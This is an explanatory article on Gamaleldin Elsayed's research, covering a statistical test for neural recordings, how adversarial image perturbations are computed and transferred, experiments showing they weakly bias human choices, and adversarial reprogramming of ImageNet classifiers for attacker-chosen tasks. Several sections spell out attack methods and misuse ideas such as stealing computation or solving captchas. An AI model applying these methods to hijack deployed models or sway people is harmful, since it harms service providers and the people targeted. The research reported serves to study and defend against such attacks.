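# Gamaleldin Elsayed's research on adversarial examples and adversarial reprogramming

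## Elsayed's background and what an adversarial example is

Gamaleldin F. Elsayed is a machine-learning researcher with a doctorate in neuroscience. His best-known work concerns ways to deliberately make neural networks go wrong. In one set of experiments, he and his co-authors found that image changes designed to fool neural networks also shift the choices of people who see the images briefly. In another, they made trained networks perform a task chosen by an attacker, a technique called adversarial reprogramming. Both grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately designed to make a model err.

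### Career

Elsayed studied electronics engineering at the American University in Cairo, with a minor in computer science. Before graduate school he was a professional athlete, and he went to the 2008 Beijing Olympics with the Egyptian sabre team. He then took two master's degrees in electrical engineering, one at KAUST in Saudi Arabia and one at Washington University in St. Louis. He completed a PhD with John P. Cunningham at Columbia University's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience in 2017, according to Google Research's profile page *Gamaleldin Fathy Elsayed*.

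He then joined Google through its AI Residency, a research training programme, and worked at Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group. During the residency he did the human-vision research published as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018). His Google Research profile, which is undated but includes papers from as late as 2023, lists him as a research scientist at Google Brain. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in April 2023, and Elsayed later co-wrote a post for the combined lab, Google DeepMind. The bibliography site csauthors.net, under *Gamaleldin F. Elsayed*, lists papers up to 2024, most on computer vision and the latest on language models.

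### Patterns in neural recordings

Elsayed's doctoral research dealt with a problem of statistical evidence in neuroscience. Neuroscientists can record many neurons at once and search the recordings for patterns that belong to the whole group rather than to any single cell. These recordings have so many dimensions that an experimenter looking for a particular pattern may well find it by chance. In *Structure in neural population recordings*, Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) asked when such a pattern is a new finding rather than an expected result of simpler, already known features of the data. Their test cases were published findings from the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in decisions and short-term memory, and the motor cortex, which controls movement.

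The motor cortex finding illustrates the worry. While an animal reaches for something, the joint activity of its motor neurons appears to rotate when plotted in a suitable plane. One interpretation is that the neurons form a dynamical system, in which the group's current state drives its next one. But each neuron's firing rate also rises and falls smoothly, and different neurons peak at different moments. Two smooth humps, one slightly later than the other, trace an arc when plotted against each other, whatever produced them. Some rotation would therefore appear even if the neurons didn't form a dynamical system, and the difficulty is working out how much.

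An editorial on the method, *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, describes the missing piece as a suitable null distribution. In other words, researchers needed to know what the data would look like with the simple features left in and the pattern of interest taken out. Shuffling the recording at random does not supply this. A shuffle destroys the smoothness along with everything else, so almost any real recording will beat it. Elsayed and Cunningham instead generated surrogate datasets, artificial recordings that share the simple features of the real one and are otherwise as random as possible. The test runs as follows:

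1. Arrange the recording as a three-way table Z, with one entry for each time t, neuron k and condition c (a condition might be one direction of reach). Subtract the averages for each time, each neuron and each condition.
2. Compute the covariances along each of the three axes. For time, the covariance between moments i and j is the sum, over all neurons k and conditions c, of Z(i,k,c) × Z(j,k,c). It is large when activity at the two moments tends to go up and down together, so this one table captures how smooth the recording is. Do the same for pairs of neurons and pairs of conditions.
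3. Among all probability distributions over whole datasets whose means and covariances match the real ones on average, find the one with the greatest entropy, i.e. the one that assumes no further structure.
4. Draw many surrogate datasets from that distribution, and run on each of them the same analysis that found the pattern in the real recording.
5. Compare the scores. Suppose that 3 surrogates out of 1,000 show as much rotation as the real neurons. Then the simple features alone produce that much rotation about 0.3% of the time, and it is hard to write the pattern off as a by-product. If 400 of them do, the pattern is just what one should have expected.

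Researchers can also add the constraints one at a time. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex*, a study of what auditory neurons do when a sound stops, used surrogates that matched the covariances across time only, then across time and neurons, then across time, neurons and conditions. If a pattern stands out against the first kind of surrogate but not the last, it comes from correlations between neurons or conditions.

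Other groups also used the test. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* applied it to recordings from people with paralysis as they spoke. Another motor cortex study, *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, showed that the result can depend on how many neurons are included. With the full set of neurons, the rotations were significantly stronger than in the surrogates. When the researchers cut the number of neurons to match the number of muscle and limb movement signals, the difference was no longer significant, although the neurons came from the same brains doing the same task. A pattern that fails the test may therefore be a by-product, or the recording may be too small to tell. Passing the test excludes only the simple explanations that the surrogates contain.

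### How to build an adversarial example

At Google, Elsayed turned to neural networks that an experimenter can inspect completely. Researchers typically study ImageNet classifiers, which are networks trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. A classifier receives an image as a list of pixel values between 0 and 255 and returns a probability for each category. An attacker adds a perturbation, a change to the original image, that shifts probability to a wrong category.

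The usual example, which Elsayed and colleagues reproduce, is a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after an attacker adds a faint perturbation. The perturbation is smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. Even when it is magnified enough to see, a person cannot recognise anything in it. It works because the attacker calculates each pixel's change from the network's parameters, and random noise of the same strength would not cause the error.

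That calculation is ordinary neural-network training turned around. In training, the images stay fixed and an algorithm adjusts the parameters. It measures the network's error with a number called the loss, computes the gradient (how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly), and moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. If X is the original image, X′ the adversarial one and y the category that the attacker wants, the attacker looks for the X′ that minimises

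−log P(y | X′)

where P(y | X′) is the probability that the network gives to the wanted category. At a probability of 1% this loss is about 4.6, and at 90% it is about 0.1, so pushing the loss down pushes the network towards the wrong answer. Left at that, the attacker could just replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. Hence the second half of the problem, a limit called epsilon (ε), the largest change allowed to any pixel value:

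|X′ᵢ − Xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

If a pixel has the value 100 and ε is 2, it may have any value from 98 to 102 in the adversarial image. Suppose the gradient shows that the wanted category becomes more probable as this pixel gets darker, and that each step of the algorithm changes the pixel by 1. The first step takes it to 99 and the second to 98. A third would take it to 97, which is out of bounds, so the algorithm puts it back to 98. The gradient may change sign as the other pixels change, and this pixel's value may then rise, but never past 102.

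It may seem odd that such small changes matter. The reason is that there are so many of them, all chosen to push the same way. A colour image of 300 by 300 pixels contains 270,000 numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that changing any one of them by a single unit shifts the loss by 0.000005. Moving one number by 2 then achieves essentially nothing. Moving all 270,000 by 2, each in its own helpful direction, lowers the loss by about 2.7, enough to raise a probability of 1% to roughly 15%. (This treats the effects as simply additive, which is accurate only for small changes, and it is why attackers usually take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each.)

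Elsayed and colleagues used this iterative method for the images they showed to people, but they required the largest change in each image to equal ε exactly, so that all the perturbations had the same maximum size. For most of the images they set ε to 32, which lets a pixel at 100 range from 68 to 132. A change that large could push pixels near either end of the scale past its limits (a pixel at 250 cannot rise by 32), so the team first compressed the original photographs into the range from 40 to 215.

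An attack like this one, which aims at a particular wrong answer, is a targeted attack. An untargeted attack lowers the probability of the correct category, regardless of which other category gains. Targeted attacks are usually harder to carry out and more informative when they work. Damaging an image can make a network or a person miss a cat, but it would not reliably make them mistake cats for dogs and dogs for cats. For the human experiments, Elsayed and colleagues built perturbations in both directions for each pair of categories.

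### Attacks without access to the model

Computing the gradient requires the network's architecture and all its parameters. An attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the parameters, as with a commercial system that only returns answers or a human brain. Black-box attacks are possible largely because of transfer, which means that an adversarial example built on one system can also fool another. The attacker builds the image using an available network and then tries it on the target.

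Elsayed and colleagues review earlier findings that adversarial examples for one network often fool another with a different architecture or different training images. Some also fool a different kind of algorithm, carrying over from a convolutional network (the usual design for image recognition at the time) to a decision tree. Others still work in the physical world, despite changes in lighting and camera. Optimising an image to fool many networks at once makes it more likely to fool a new one, probably because the perturbation must then rely on something the networks have in common rather than on the quirks of one.

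Elsayed and colleagues relied heavily on this, optimising each image against ten networks at once. They then tested the images on two other networks that they had not used to make them. The attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the category and the type of image.

One of those two networks had been through adversarial training, the best-known defence, in which developers add correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. It classified 77.6% of ImageNet's clean validation photographs correctly, against 78.0% for a network of the same design without the defence. But the new images also fooled it more than half the time. Adversarial training makes a model resist the sort of example it was trained on, but doesn't guarantee resistance to examples built elsewhere, by another method or with a larger ε.

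### Two common misunderstandings

Adversarial examples can include changes that people can see, although they are often described as invisible changes to an image, partly because of the panda example. Elsayed and colleagues mention an adversarial patch, designed to work from several viewpoints, that causes networks to report a toaster and has visibly toaster-like features. Their own perturbations were large enough for people to notice on the screen, because they chose a size (an ε of 32) that would improve the chances of transfer to human viewers. If adversarial examples had to be imperceptible, none could exist for humans, since changing what a person takes an image to be already changes what that person perceives.

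Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example by the mistake it causes. The other misunderstanding is that it is an input on which a model and a human disagree. This too would make it impossible to fool a human, because human judgment would always count as correct. Elsayed and colleagues illustrate the difference with prime numbers. Whether a number is prime has a correct answer, but people in a hurry will often get it wrong, and a model that copied their guesses would be a bad model.

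Photographs are harder to judge, because nothing like arithmetic can settle what they show. A perturbed image is no longer a photograph of a real scene, so its true category is not obvious. The team therefore counted an adversarial image as misclassified if the model's answer differed from the label that humans gave to the clean original. This assumes that the perturbation is too small to change the true category, which the team defends on the ground that people with unlimited viewing time generally still see the original object. The standard is reasonable for judging machines, or people who get only a glimpse, but it would not work for an attack meant to fool people with unlimited time, because their judgment is the standard. The team acknowledges that such an attack would need a better source of truth than human labels.

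## Do images built to fool machines also influence people?

People who look at the altered panda photograph still see a panda. Until 2018, researchers generally took this to mean that adversarial examples don't affect human vision, but nobody had tested the idea thoroughly. Elsayed and colleagues did so in 2018, and Elsayed then worked on a larger study published in 2023. In both studies, perturbations computed for networks pushed people's choices in the same direction as the networks' choices, but much more weakly.

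### The 2018 experiment

To help the perturbations transfer from the ten networks to people, the team tried to make the networks' input more like a person's. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so a viewer would miss a perturbation that depends on fine detail at the edge of a picture. The team put a "retinal layer" in front of each network, which blurs the image increasingly with distance from its centre. They based the amount of blur on measurements of macaque vision and on the size and distance of the screen.

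Most people don't know ImageNet's finer categories, such as Chesapeake Bay retriever, so the team merged some of them into three pairs of familiar ones: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. For the main comparison they kept a perturbed photograph only if it fooled all ten networks.

The 38 participants sat in a dim room, 61 cm from the screen. An image appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each, which mask the image and cut short the brain's processing of it. The participant then had to press one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog", with no option for "neither" or "don't know". At such speeds people make mistakes even on clean photographs, so a small change in the error rate becomes measurable. The brief display also leaves little time for later visual areas to send signals back to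 earlier ones, a kind of feedback that the ten networks lacked.

People made more mistakes on perturbed photographs (at an epsilon of 32) than on clean ones. Because any visual clutter might have that effect, the team also tested each photograph with its perturbation turned upside down. A flipped perturbation is just as strong and has nearly the same statistics, but its details no longer line up with the object. Flipped perturbations changed the answers of the two held-out networks on at most 1.5% of images. Clutter alone should have caused as many human errors with flipped perturbations as with unflipped ones, but the flipped ones caused fewer on average.

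| Pair | Participants | Less accurate on adversarial than on clean images | Less accurate on adversarial than on flipped images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Averaged over all trials, the difference between adversarial and flipped images was clear for the pets and the vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

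The flipped control does not rule out that a perturbation lined up with a cat might spoil the cat's features without suggesting a dog. The team therefore added a "false" condition, in which participants saw a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, perturbed towards either cat or dog at a slightly larger epsilon of 40, and still had to press "cat" or "dog". Both answers are wrong, and spoiling an aeroplane's features gives no reason to prefer either. If the perturbation carried no information that people could use, they would choose the answer the picture was perturbed towards half the time. They chose it significantly more often in all three groups, with the strongest effect for spiders and snakes and the weakest for vegetables. Participants also answered fastest where the effect was strongest. The bias was significant among their quicker responses but not among their slowest, which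 the team interprets as a sign that a successful perturbation made people more confident.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues suggested that cats and dogs may simply look alike at a glance. The controls mostly rule out this explanation, since the flipped images used the same cats and dogs and the aeroplane resembles neither. The reviewer also objected that people generally see the world without a time limit, which the 2018 experiment did not address.

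### Smaller perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), with Elsayed as last-named author, addressed the problem of time in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. The first of the paper's five main experiments is a reanalysis of the 2018 data, not a replication. It has the same 38 participants, split the same way among the three pairs, and according to a note on the data, the 2018 paper originally presented it. The reanalysis estimates that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher for adversarial images than for flipped ones (95% confidence interval).

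The team also questioned their own earlier result, because a perturbation with an epsilon of 32 may hide the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, while a flipped one hides something less useful. They gave the cat-and-dog task to 50 new people without a time limit, and the error rate was still 13.5% for adversarial images against 8.9% for the controls. They accept that hidden features could therefore explain some of the 2018 effect. This objection does not apply to the false condition, where the images contained no cat or dog to hide.

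Experiments 2 to 4 dropped the time limit and used smaller perturbations, with an epsilon of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Online participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions showed the same object, so the object could not help them choose. Participants' screens and seating would vary, so the team optimised the perturbations to keep working when the image was rotated, rescaled or shifted.

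| Experiment | The two versions | Strength | Possible confound | Average bias above 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (389 people) | A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | The question is a natural one | The perturbation may just sharpen or blur the cat | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 (396 people) | Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | The two perturbations have the same statistics | One version may look more distorted | 5 to 7 points |
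| 4 (389 people) | Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object pushed towards "truck" | The same pair gets different answers to different questions | The question is odd, and people may interpret it differently | 5 to 7 points |

A separate check partly confirmed the confound in Experiment 3. People found the adversarial versions more distorted, but distortion did not explain their choices in the experiment itself. The results of Experiment 4 are the hardest to attribute to image quality, because someone who always picks the sharper picture, or the more damaged one, would pick the same picture whether the question was about cats or trucks.

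The effect grew with epsilon, but it was already detectable in all three experiments at an epsilon of 2. In Experiment 4 at that size, people chose the favoured image on 52% of trials, where guessing would give about 50%. One would expect this result if the perturbation determined 40 of every 1,000 choices and people guessed on the rest. A network that the team had not used to make the images favoured the intended one 85.3% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the perturbation would have determined about 706 of every 1,000 of the network's choices.

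Nobody could detect such an effect in one person, because 1,000 coin flips give a count of heads at least 20 away from 500 about one time in five. The 2023 result depends on thousands of choices by hundreds of people. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, a post for Google DeepMind, that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

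Veerabadran and colleagues found no sign that a few unusual images were responsible for the result in Experiment 4, or that people responded mainly to conspicuous changes such as a texture across an empty sky. People made few errors when naming the object in a single image, even at an epsilon of 16. Images that influenced a held-out network more also tended to influence people more, but the correlations were weak (0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments).

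It is less clear how specific the influence is. Experiment 4 always paired an animal with a manufactured object: sheep with chair, dog with bottle, cat with truck, and elephant with clock. A participant might beat chance by noticing a slightly furrier texture, without seeing anything specific to cats. The 2018 false condition is more informative because it made people choose between a cat and a dog, but it needed a perturbation 20 times as large.

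### Why people and networks might agree

One possible explanation is that the networks work like the visual system. Convolutional networks, which Elsayed's team attacked in 2018, took their basic design from it. They apply small filters across the image and build up from local features to whole objects. Self-attention networks came from language processing. They divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other, however far apart. If people were susceptible because of a network's brain-like design, convolutional networks should produce the more effective perturbations.

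In a version of Experiment 4, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people chose the favoured image 51.5% of the time with perturbations from convolutional networks and 52.5% with those from self-attention networks. Both figures were above chance, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. Experiment 5 compared the two network types directly. Its 396 participants saw two versions of the same photograph, one perturbed by each type of network towards, say, "cat", and had to choose the more cat-like one. They clearly preferred the self-attention version.

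The self-attention networks relied somewhat more on shape, as people do, and their perturbations contained more edges, often along the contours of the original object. People tended to prefer the image whose perturbation had stronger edges, but the correlation was only 0.16, so edges account for little of the preference.

The researchers conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to the higher-order statistics of natural images, which are regularities that involve many pixels together, such as how contours continue or which textures go with which shapes. A network trained on enough photographs will learn these regularities whatever its design, and so will a person over a lifetime of seeing. This explanation fits the comparison of the two designs, but the experiments did not isolate any particular regularity and show that it influences people.

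In 2018 the team suspected that the retinal layer was important for transfer to people, but they changed their view after they could not detect a reliable benefit from it in their 2023 study.

### The dispute over how much people and networks agree

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested whether people could guess the labels that networks gave to several kinds of perturbed image and to patterns that most people would call meaningless but that networks confidently label as familiar objects. People matched the network on 74% of the meaningless patterns when choosing between two labels, and about 90% of participants beat chance when choosing among 48. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human and machine classification are robustly related, even for images that look like television static.

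Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and objected to how agreement was counted. In the 48-label task, a participant who matched the network on just 2 of 48 images counted as agreeing with it. About 45% of blindfolded participants would also meet this standard. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of images, against 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched it on even half.

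They then ran five experiments of their own. One image contained a glowing orange curve that a network labels "volcano". That label is a decent guess against random alternatives, but a much less obvious choice when the alternatives are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten such images, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with well-chosen ones, where chance was 25%. With a new set of static-like images, agreement was at chance. They argue that people make educated guesses from a colour or a curve, which narrows down the options without identifying the object.

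Dujmović and colleagues extend this reading to the 2018 experiment. They accept that it found a real effect, but stress that human accuracy fell by less than 10% on images that networks misclassified with high confidence. They seem right that the effect was small. However, their own experiments used very different images, with features that people could see and reason about, so the results provide little evidence about whether a barely visible perturbation can bias a choice. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda photograph, even in a forced choice. The 2023 experiments found a slight bias with perturbations not much larger than the panda's, so that doubt now looks too strong, at least about whether any influence exists.

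### Stronger effects from robust networks

Perturbations built with adversarially trained networks can affect people far more, as Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. Participants saw one image for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and chose among nine animal categories. With the largest perturbations in the main comparison, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers designed perturbations to make people see a particular animal, participants chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

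That last result is consistent with the 2023 study that Elsayed worked on. When people name a single picture, the original animal largely determines their answer, so a faint influence would hardly show. The study used paired comparisons to remove the original animal's advantage.

The networks probably differed because adversarial training makes a network ignore faint patterns, so an attacker has to add something closer to the actual features of another animal. The perturbations were also fairly large. Gaziv and colleagues limited the total change to the image rather than the change to each pixel, and their limit was enough to move every pixel value by about 20 on the 0 to 255 scale. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. It is therefore debatable whether these people were fooled or the picture had come to show a different animal.

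Robust networks do not always classify images as people do, either. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two of four robust networks gave confident but different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority answer of other people matched them about 86% of the time. The 50% average is partly a result of the study's design, because each choice agreed with one network and disagreed with the other. A better test is the result for 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

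Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to tailor images to individuals. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, they generated ambiguous handwritten digits that networks find hard to classify, and collected 116,715 judgments of them from 246 people. Networks tuned to one person's answers predicted that person about 5 percentage points better than a network tuned to the whole group. The researchers then used pairs of tuned networks to make digits that two particular people would read differently, and succeeded significantly more often than a random baseline. Because the digits were ambiguous by design, this is weaker evidence about clear photographs with small changes.

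Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in the late stages of object recognition, in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They used an artificial neural network to design nearly imperceptible image changes that would raise activity at chosen recording sites without affecting neighbouring sites. In one case, a site that fired 54 to 294 times a second for ordinary images averaged 514 for the altered ones. The measured effects were smaller and less precise than the network predicted, and the experiment did not test what the monkeys took the images to be. Still, the results make the small human biases less surprising, since a visual system can evidently respond strongly to changes that are hard to see.

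### Could someone use this to manipulate people?

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues raised the possibility that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the person look unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy, and so affect an election. Their experiment used images of cats, dogs, spiders, snakes and vegetables, and did not measure trust.

In their 2023 paper, Veerabadran and colleagues say they did not directly test practical implications. They say their research suggests that an attack might make a politician's photograph look more cat-like or dog-like, but they call it an open question whether an attack could make the politician look more trustworthy. They are concerned because a weak effect on each person can still be reliable across a population, and because software can produce targeted perturbations automatically and on a large scale.

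The argument about scale is sound but limited, because the 52% comes from people who had no other basis for choosing. A voter usually has many other reasons to prefer a candidate, and nobody in these experiments had to weigh a perturbation against reasons like those. In the closest test, people named a single image, and the object itself was enough to keep errors low.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who co-authored both studies with Elsayed, said in the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* that targeted manipulation of people was one of his largest personal fears about AI in the medium term. He imagined video, audio and text generated for one person from their online history, and took the image experiments as a hint that such precise control of a brain might be possible. This is his own view, and it extrapolates a long way from a bias he put at 2 to 3% for the smallest perturbations.

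Elsayed and Mozer make more modest claims in their January 2024 post. They write that the findings raise critical questions for AI safety and security, and call for more research on how such technologies affect people as well as machines. They also suggest that researchers could measure which perturbations sway people and use this to judge how closely a vision model matches human vision, in the hope that closer models will be harder to fool. The 2023 paper lists several other possible ways to make models more robust, including feedback connections, training on several tasks at once, and models that represent individual objects separately, a type of model Elsayed has also worked on.

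## Making a trained network perform an attacker's task

An ordinary adversarial example changes a network's answer on the task it was trained for. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made networks perform different tasks. They took networks trained to name the object in a photograph and had them count squares, read handwritten digits and classify a different set of pictures, all without changing the networks' parameters. Unlike in a targeted attack, where the attacker picks the answers in advance, in adversarial reprogramming the attacker wants the network to compute them.

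### Counting squares with a photograph classifier

The simplest of the three tasks uses images of 36 by 36 pixels, each containing between 1 and 10 white squares on a 4 by 4 grid. The networks take larger images, 299 by 299 pixels in the team's example. The attacker therefore places the small image in the centre of a larger one and fills the border with a learned pattern, called the adversarial program.

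The network can still only output one of its ImageNet labels, so the attacker decides beforehand how many squares each of ten labels will stand for. "Tench" (a fish) means one square, "goldfish" two, "white shark" three, and so on up to "ostrich" for ten. If the network labels the combined image "white shark", the attacker reads this as three squares.

In symbols, the input map is

A = tanh(W ⊙ M)

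X_adv = X̃ + A

where X̃ is the small image padded with zeros to full size and A is the adversarial program. W holds the numbers to be learned, one for each colour value of each pixel. The mask M is 0 where the small image sits and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry, so the program leaves the centre alone. (The team used the mask only to make the pictures easier to interpret.) The tanh function squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1, which is how these networks represent pixels. For the counting task, the border contains about 264,000 adjustable values.

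The output map h is the list of label meanings, so h(3) is "white shark". The attacker then looks for the W that minimises, on average over many training images,

−log P(h(y) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

where y is the true count. The first term is the same loss as in a targeted attack, with the label that stands for the right count as the wanted category. The second discourages large values in W, to reduce overfitting, and λ sets how much this matters. The same A has to work for every image, whereas an ordinary attack computes a new perturbation for each one. It also needs no epsilon, because nobody has to mistake the result for a normal photograph. Once the program is ready, the attacker only has to add it to each new image and look up the meaning of the reply.

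### Why a linear model cannot be reprogrammed

A linear model gives each label a score of v·x + u·a, where x is the small image, a is the program, and v and u are fixed weights. The program's contribution, u·a, is the same whatever the image contains.

Suppose that "tench" leads "goldfish" by 2 points on an image with one square, and by 5 points on an image with two. The attacker needs "tench" to lead on the first image and "goldfish" to lead on the second. A program can add any constant to the lead of "tench" on both images, but the second lead will stay 3 points larger than the first, so no constant works. The program can make the model favour one label on every image, but it can't change how the model processes the image.

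Neural networks avoid this limit because they contain nonlinear units. A common type, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the program feeds a large negative number into a ReLU, the unit outputs zero for every image and has no effect on the answer. By turning off some units and leaving others active, a program can select which of the network's existing features determine the answer.

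### Results on six networks

Elsayed and colleagues attacked six ImageNet classifiers. Besides counting, they made the classifiers sort handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten categories, so guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The table shows accuracy on test images.

| Network | Counting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MNIST with shuffled pixels | MNIST, untrained network |
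|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93% | 97.5% | 69.1% | 97.1% | 45.4% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.5% | 66.8% | 97.2% | 18.6% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94% | 97.4% | 67.2% | 96.8% | 11.4% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63% | 95.3% | 62.1% | 96.9% | 10.3% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43% | 96.6% | 63.0% | 96.8% | 17.6% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66% | 95.0% | 58.6% | 97.2% | 93.3% |

The counting scores are the highest but not the most informative, because the test images had almost certainly appeared in training. There are only 58,650 ways to place 1 to 10 squares on 16 grid points, and the programs were trained on millions of samples. The MNIST test used digits that were not in the training data, and accuracy was about the same as on the training digits. The CIFAR-10 scores are moderate, near those of simple fully connected networks trained for the task.

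Adversarial training did practically nothing to prevent reprogramming. An adversarially trained Inception V3 classified the digits with 97.52% accuracy when reprogrammed, against 97.53% for the ordinary version. The team suggests that adversarial training prepares a network for small perturbations of the kind of image it was trained on, while an adversarial program can be large and comes with a different kind of image.

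Digits and photographs both contain edges and curves, so the team tested whether the networks were reusing what they had learned about shapes. They scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way, which destroys the shapes but keeps the information. Accuracy was about the same, and slightly higher for some networks.

The team also made the program harder to notice by shrinking the border, reducing the program to a nearly imperceptible strength, or hiding both the program and a scrambled digit inside an ordinary photograph. Reprogramming still worked in each case, though less accurately.

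Reprogramming mostly failed on networks with random, untrained parameters, which the team took as evidence that the original training matters. But an untrained ResNet V2 50 reached 93% accuracy, so random parameters alone can't explain the failures. The team suggested that poor scaling of signals in untrained networks may be the cause.

### When does it work?

In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) tried to reprogram a small network trained on handwritten Chinese digits to recognize the Arabic digits of MNIST. This looked easier than reprogramming a photograph classifier, but the network reached only 19% accuracy. The failure surprised them and became the starting point for their paper.

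Their explanation concerns gradients. For each training image, the gradient indicates how to change the border to improve the answer on that image. A program has to serve all the images at once, so it can only follow the average. If the individual gradients point in conflicting directions, they cancel out. The team measures this with

r = ‖g‖₁ / average of ‖gᵢ‖₁

where gᵢ is the gradient for image i, g is the average gradient, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. With two images and two pixels, gradients of (2, −1) and (1, −2) average to (1.5, −1.5), and r is 1. Gradients of (2, −1) and (−2, 1) average to zero, and so r is 0.

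Across 14 combinations of network and task, the alignment measure r had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy when the team measured it after training the program. ImageNet networks that read digits with 90% to 98% accuracy had an r of about 0.2, while the combinations that failed outright had an r of 0.03 to 0.06. A larger border improved accuracy, though less than alignment did, and similarity between the old and new tasks did not help.

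However, r measured before training had no significant correlation with accuracy. The two networks trained on Chinese digits started with an r above 0.9 and still failed. A likely reason is that an untouched network puts nearly all the new images into one or two categories. The gradients then all push away from those categories, so they are well aligned but don't help the network tell a 3 from a 7. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, object that a correlation found only after training is unsurprising and that it's unclear how it could be used to predict success. Their objection seems right. The measure describes a successful program well, but an attacker or defender would want to know whether a program will work before it is built.

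Englert and Lazić proved that some random networks can be reprogrammed. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with two layers of weights and no more units than input values. The new task is to tell a pattern of positive and negative pixels from its opposite after random flips have corrupted both. They construct a program that leaves alone the units that happen to help with this task and pushes those that hinder it towards zero. For large enough inputs, and within limits on the task's difficulty, the expected accuracy comes as close to 100% as one likes.

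Englert and Lazić also revisited the untrained image networks. All the networks they tested contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so under the software's default settings these layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić passed 50 images of random noise through each network once to record plausible averages, then froze the network. Programs trained on these networks reached 88.8% to 91.8% accuracy on MNIST for five designs and 72.0% for the sixth. Inception V3 reached 90.2%, compared with 45.4% in the original experiment, and ResNet V2 101 reached 90.9%, compared with 17.6%.

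The original observation holds for the networks as Elsayed and colleagues set them up, but most of the failure seems to have come from poor scaling, as they suspected. Training on photographs is not necessary for a task as easy as MNIST. Such training still appears to help, since the trained networks scored 95% or more, but the comparison isn't exact because the best later results came from blending a faint enlarged digit into the program instead of putting a border around it. Nobody in either study reprogrammed an untrained network for anything as hard as CIFAR-10.

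Training can even make a network harder to reprogram, because a program can only select from the features the network has. Englert and Lazić proved that if a two-layer network trains for long enough on two very cleanly separated classes, its units collapse onto at most two directions, and for many new tasks no program will do much better than guessing. This agrees with Zheng and colleagues' view that a network trained on a small, simple dataset learns a simple function, however large it is.

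### What an attacker would need

Elsayed and colleagues describe theft of computation as the most direct misuse. An attacker might make the classifier in a cloud photo service solve captchas, the puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups, in order to create spam accounts. They consider it more dangerous that someone could use a service for a task that breaks the provider's ethical rules.

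The method Elsayed's team used needs white-box access, which makes stealing computation rather pointless. An attacker who has the network's parameters can run a private copy or retrain it. Training the adversarial program also takes computation on the attacker's own machines. For MNIST on Inception V3, the team's settings amount to 24 million image presentations (60,000 steps with 400 images each). The attacker would have to classify millions of digits on the victim's machines to save as much computation as the training used. An attacker could probably manage with much less training, but a small network built to classify digits would also need little computation.

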